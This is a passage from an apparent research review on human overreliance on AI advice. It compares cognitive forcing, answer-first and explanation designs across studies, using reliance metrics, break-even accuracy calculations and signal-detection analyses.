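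These gains depended on information that a real system wouldn't have. The researchers gave the software data on whether the AI was right, as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, and the policy learned to withhold help mostly when the AI was wrong. A system with that information could correct its own answer. Real confidence figures are less reliable, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Harvard's engineering school says the system accounts for the AI's confidence and improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today, but the experiments compared it with only three alternatives, which didn't include an answer-first design.

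Learning was harder to improve, and people never learned significantly more under the learning policy than with the usual recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more when they always got an explanation without a recommendation (p = .04), but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (p = .04). Gajos and Mamykina could not have seen this increase in mistakes in their nutrition experiments, because their AI was always right.

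Better results did not come with less enjoyment. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more. Perceived learning again differed from measured learning in the second experiment, where people with high need for cognition thought they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with ordinary help, but their test scores did not differ significantly.

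### Whether forcing favours people who like thinking

The meal experiment raised the worry that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking (those with high need for cognition), but the evidence was weak. Explanations without a recommendation seemed to help these people more in the nutrition experiments, but seemed to help people with low need for cognition more in the larger exercise experiment.

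Studies disagree on how need for cognition relates to overreliance. In the meal experiment, people with high need for cognition accepted more wrong advice when given simple explanations. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* found only a marginal link between the trait and overreliance, and Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliers had lower need for cognition. A questionnaire about the trait is therefore a poor way to decide who needs forcing.

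Buçinca and colleagues answer the objection by tailoring the help, and their accuracy policies did benefit both groups. But tailoring to need for cognition probably wasn't the reason, because the two groups' accuracy policies did not differ significantly (p = .10). The learning policies did differ (p = .002) but brought no reliable benefit. Nobody received the policy meant for the other group, so the experiments can't show that matching people to policies mattered.

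Watching what people do looks more promising than giving them a questionnaire. Swaroop and colleagues' probes do this. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that also does this, learning which kind of support suits a person while they work. Srinivasan and Thomason object that such a tool assumes people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way, when their trust may change with every mistake they see.

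Tailoring also raises a fairness problem, because a system that records who dislikes thinking or who accepts wrong advice holds information that an employer could use against those users. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should choose the system's goals and which of their traits it can track. But users given this choice may turn off the forcing step that helps them, just as the physics students might have chosen the lecture.

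## How the choice of measure decides which design looks better

In the meal experiment, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 27% on questions where the AI's advice was wrong, but average accuracy hardly changed. Whether forcing succeeded depends on how much weight those questions get. Their weight in an average is the share of questions on which the AI is wrong, and researchers choose that share in most experiments.

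### The arithmetic of average accuracy

Overall accuracy combines accuracy on right-advice and wrong-advice cases:

*A* = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Here *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *R* is people's accuracy on those cases, and *W* is their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues published *A* and *W* for the choice of ingredient but not *R*. Their AI was right on nine of 12 questions, so *p* is 0.75 and the formula supplies the missing figure:

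- Simple explanations: *R* = (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- Forcing: *R* = (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the two effects almost cancelled out in overall accuracy (−3.75 and +4.75 points).

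A different AI would tip the balance. The table keeps *R* and *W* fixed and changes only how often the AI is right.

| AI's accuracy | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% |
| 75% (the experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 95% | 69% | 65% |

The two designs tie when the loss equals the gain, which means 0.05*p* = 0.19(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.19 / 0.24, or about 0.79. Forcing gives a better average than simple explanations only when the AI is less accurate than this.

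These figures are only an illustration. Rounding in the averages alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84. The averages also have standard errors of two or three points, so the 5-point loss may not be real. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same however often the AI errs. Someone who has seen few mistakes would probably accept more advice, both right and wrong, and nobody knows how a forcing step would change that.

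The break-even point also depends on what counts as a right answer. If people had to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, the same calculation gives an *R* of 46% with simple explanations and 41% with forcing, and a *W* of 3% and 9% respectively. The designs then tie at an AI accuracy of about 56%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, forcing would do better if only the ingredient counted, but simple explanations would do better if the replacement counted too.

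Cognitive forcing has a clearer advantage when each design is compared with using no AI. By the same arithmetic, simple explanations beat working alone only if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time, while for forcing the threshold is about 45%. Forcing does less harm when the AI is poor, which matters to anyone who doesn't know how accurate their AI is.

### More agreement or better judgement

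A design can raise accuracy in two quite different ways. It can help people tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them accept more advice of both kinds from an AI that is usually right. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It needs the share of right advice that people accept, *H*, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, *F*:

- Discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
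- Criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, *d*′ is 0. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice, whether it is right or wrong.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suits this analysis because it had only two possible answers, so anyone who didn't reject the advice accepted it. *F* is therefore 100% minus the share of wrong advice that people rejected. The table compares people who saw only the AI's overall verdict with people who also saw its separate verdicts and its explanations.

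| | Overall verdict only | Everything shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (*H*) | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice (*F*) | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right answers overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

People who saw everything accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, by similar amounts. Their discrimination was 0.07 higher, about half the standard error of the difference when every decision is treated as independent. If only their criterion for accepting advice had changed, overall accuracy would still have risen to about 65.8%. So roughly four of the five percentage points gained came from agreeing with the AI more often.

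The paper nevertheless reports better "appropriate reliance", because it uses that term for the share of final answers that were right. That share rose by five points while people rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%, though a test across all four groups found no significant difference in rejection). The researchers acknowledge that richer displays did not help people tell good advice from bad, but a reader who sees only the headline measure could easily assume they did.

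Agreeing with the AI more often raised accuracy because these participants were already rejecting too much of its advice. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blindly following more of an AI's advice can raise expected accuracy without improving judgement. They add that two designs can raise accuracy equally, one by making people accept more advice and the other by making them accept less.

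In the meal experiment, people could reject the AI's ingredient and still pick a wrong one, so *F* has to come from the paper's separate overreliance figures (64% with simple explanations and 48% with forcing). Using these figures and the estimates of 72% and 67% for right advice, discrimination is about 0.22 with simple explanations and 0.49 with forcing.

Forcing therefore seems to have made people more selective about which of the AI's proposals they accepted, not just warier of all of them. This may not have come from reading the explanations, though, because people who relied on their own knowledge of food would also be more selective.

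### Formal measures of appropriate reliance

Signal detection doesn't record what people would have answered alone. A popular pair of measures does, by asking for an answer before the advice and then looking only at disagreements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define them as follows:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
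- **Relative self-reliance.** Of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. Accepting everything scores 100% on the first, and ignoring the AI scores 100% on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the pair of measures with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on half of the 16 reviews. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's answers.

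| | Recommendation only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlights increased relative AI reliance (p = .05) without significantly changing relative self-reliance (p = .54). Without highlights, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements where the AI was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. The similar rates suggest that they were about equally reluctant to switch in both cases. The researchers instead read the 71.9% of cases where people rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With highlights, people switched in 38.9% of disagreements where the AI was right and 30.5% of those where it was wrong, so comparing both measures shows that they became a little more selective.

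Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no test, which counts reliance as appropriate only if it produces complementary performance, meaning that people with AI advice do better than either people or the AI alone. Neither group passed. The suggested shortcut for checking this is whether people correct more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones. But meeting that condition guarantees only that people do better than the AI. Without highlights, people scored above the AI's 50% but below their own score before seeing its advice.

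The pair has a more serious limitation when comparing forcing designs. It requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which may itself reduce overreliance. The researchers suspect this is why their participants switched so rarely. Designs that show advice straight away don't collect a first answer, so researchers can't calculate the pair directly for them. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing answers from those of people who worked alone, which would be another approximation.

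Guo and colleagues take a different approach, based on how much each kind of mistake costs. They start from the score of their ideal decision-maker, who always sides with whichever answer is more likely to be right. They then ask how well someone could do if they sided with the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but chose the best cases for it. Writing *I* for the ideal score, *I*ᵧ for this restricted ideal and *S* for the person's actual score:

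- Reliance loss = (*I* − *I*ᵧ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (*I*ᵧ − *S*) / Δ

The unit Δ is the difference between the ideal score and the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever is better. Reliance loss measures the harm from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss the harm from siding with it in the wrong cases.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a person and an AI give different answers on 100 photographs, each with two possible labels. The AI is right on 63 of the 70 sharp photographs but only 9 of the 30 blurred ones, so the person is right on the other 21 blurred ones. An ideal decision-maker sides with the AI on the sharp photographs and with the person on the blurred ones, and gets 63 + 21 = 84 right. Always siding with the AI gets 72 right, so Δ is 84 − 72 = 12.

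| | Ideal | Always sides with the AI | Sides with it on 70 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 100 | 84 | 72 | 59 |
| Relative AI reliance | 87.5% | 100% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 0% | 30% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The person who always sides with the AI gets more right answers than the one who chooses at random. But the random chooser has no reliance loss, because they side with the AI exactly as often as they should (70% of the time), and they keep more of their own right answers. Neither does better on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The person who always sides with the AI does better on the sum of Guo and colleagues' two losses (1 against 2.1) and on the share of disagreements that end in a right answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* lists as another measure.

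Even the ideal decision-maker scores below 100% on relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The AI is wrong on seven sharp photographs, and no one in the example can tell which seven. Fok and Weld object to grading by outcome for this reason. A low score on either measure doesn't always mean the person decided badly.

Separating the two losses can change how we interpret an old result. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results for the law school admission questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People in every group sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions. Lowering everyone's trust in the AI would therefore have helped little. People needed help judging which recommendations to follow, but none of the explanations significantly reduced either loss.

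Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed Fogliato's earlier forecasting experiment, in which answering before or after seeing the algorithm's prediction had made no difference to accuracy. They found that answering first brought people closer to following the algorithm as often as they ideally should, but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

These diagnoses depend on knowing how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main analysis in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes, so it probably overestimates both ideal performance and the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions. Their framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, which fits forecasts poorly because people can choose a number in between.

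Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) later turned this way of measuring into a design in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They adapted SHAP feature scores to highlight information that adds to what the person already knows. People who saw these scores with the AI's predictions reduced their errors more, compared with working unaided, than people who saw ordinary SHAP scores. This result is about average error, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

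### Proxy tasks and user ratings

Some studies show people an explanation and ask them to predict the AI's decision instead of making the decision themselves, on the theory that a good explanation makes the AI predictable. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the design that does best on such a proxy task also does best when people make real decisions.

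In both tasks, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each meal, using the same 24 photographs. It was right 75% of the time. Its decisions were explained with either four photographs of meals it judged similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision, with one kind of explanation in each half of the task.

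| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Real decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answer preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people making the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient list more. Yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes with similar meals (p = .01). Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations. By the same break-even calculation as before, similar meals would give higher average accuracy unless the AI were right more than about 83% of the time.

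The researchers think this is because people have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but can just accept the AI's answer when making a real decision. In the proxy task, people found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding. In the real task, they may have skipped the effort of studying a list and followed the AI, or taken the list as a sign that the AI was competent. In their 2021 paper, Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task works like a strong forcing design, so it will tend to make an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice.

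Ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the explanation that helped people catch more mistakes, but the task's performance measure showed no difference. Someone with only the proxy results could not have known which measure to believe.

Asking people to think aloud may distort results in the same way. When 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, the doctors who tried the SLOW checklist while thinking aloud may have felt more careful partly because they were talking.

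People in the real task also did better with explanations than without (74% compared with 68%, p = .02). That comparison is weaker than it looks because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the test seems to have treated the 2,016 answers from this group of 84 people as if each came from a different person.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Average accuracy is the right measure when all mistakes are about equally harmful and the AI is wrong as often in the experiment as it will be in use. The second condition often fails. A hospital that plans to use an AI with 95% accuracy learns little from an average measured with an AI that was 75% accurate. Separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful, because the hospital can weight them by its own AI's error rate.

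When the AI is seldom wrong, there is a strong case for comparing designs by average accuracy across all decisions. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the estimates from the meal experiment still hold, then in 1,000 decisions cognitive forcing would prevent about two mistakes in the ten cases where the AI is wrong and cause about 50 in the 990 where it is right. Anyone who looked only at the wrong-advice cases would favor forcing, even though it causes about 48 more mistakes than it prevents.

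This can reverse when some mistakes are more serious than others. If a mistake on a wrong-advice case is *k* times as serious as one on a right-advice case, the designs tie when 0.05*p* = 0.19*k*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 5, the break-even accuracy rises from 79% to 95%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, *k* would have to exceed about 26 for forcing to be the better design.

The harm a mistake does usually depends on what the mistake is, not on whether the AI also made it. A doctor can miss a tumour by accepting the AI's wrong "no tumour" or by rejecting its correct "tumour". Treating overreliance as the serious error would count only the first case as serious. It is safer to rate the harm of each outcome, such as a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy, and add up the harm under each design. Guo and colleagues' framework allows this because it scores decisions by their payoff.

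Accuracy on wrong-advice cases is the natural measure when the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. It is also useful when nobody knows how often the AI will fail, for instance because it will soon be used on unfamiliar cases. But it should never appear alone, because people can score well on it by ignoring the AI. In the meal experiment, the group without AI was the most accurate on the questions where the AI's advice was wrong.

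For trainees, and for anyone who may have to work without the system, learning matters more than accuracy while using it. The two can conflict. In the larger exercise experiment, explanations without a recommendation led some people to learn more but also to make more mistakes. Those mistakes might be acceptable in practice questions, but not when treating patients.

Ratings are the right measure of whether people find a design tolerable, which matters most when they can switch it off. But ratings are a poor substitute for the other measures. Participants preferred the ingredient list even though they made more mistakes with it.

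### The designs side by side

The table lists some of the main results for the four outcomes. A dash means there is no result to compare, and every row has at least one. Answer-first designs appear in three rows, with different results in each.

| Design and comparison | Experiment | Average accuracy | When the AI was wrong | Learning | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, against a confidence figure | Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | No significant change | Less accurate | – | Expert version seemed more helpful, but untested |
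| Explanation, against a bare recommendation | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used cars | Higher | No significant change | – | – |
| Highlighted path, against a bare recommendation | Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | – | Less overreliance | – | – |
| Three forcing designs, against simple explainable AI | Buçinca and colleagues, choice of ingredient | No significant change | More accurate, less overreliance | – | More complex; no significant change in trust or preference |
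| Answer first, against immediate advice | Green and Chen, forecasts | Higher | – | – | – |
| Answer first, against immediate advice | Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays | Slightly lower | Followed fewer mistakes | – | AI seemed less useful |
| Answer first, against minimal feedback | Gajos and Mamykina, nutrition | Higher with the AI's help | – | No clear gain | – |
| Explanation without a recommendation, against minimal feedback | Gajos and Mamykina, nutrition | Higher with the AI's help | – | Higher | – |
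| Contrast with a predicted choice, against an ordinary explanation | Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, exercise | No clear change | No less overreliance | Higher | – |
| Counter-explanation when trust is high, against none | Srinivasan and Thomason, science questions and diagnosis | Higher at those moments | Less overreliance at those moments | – | – |
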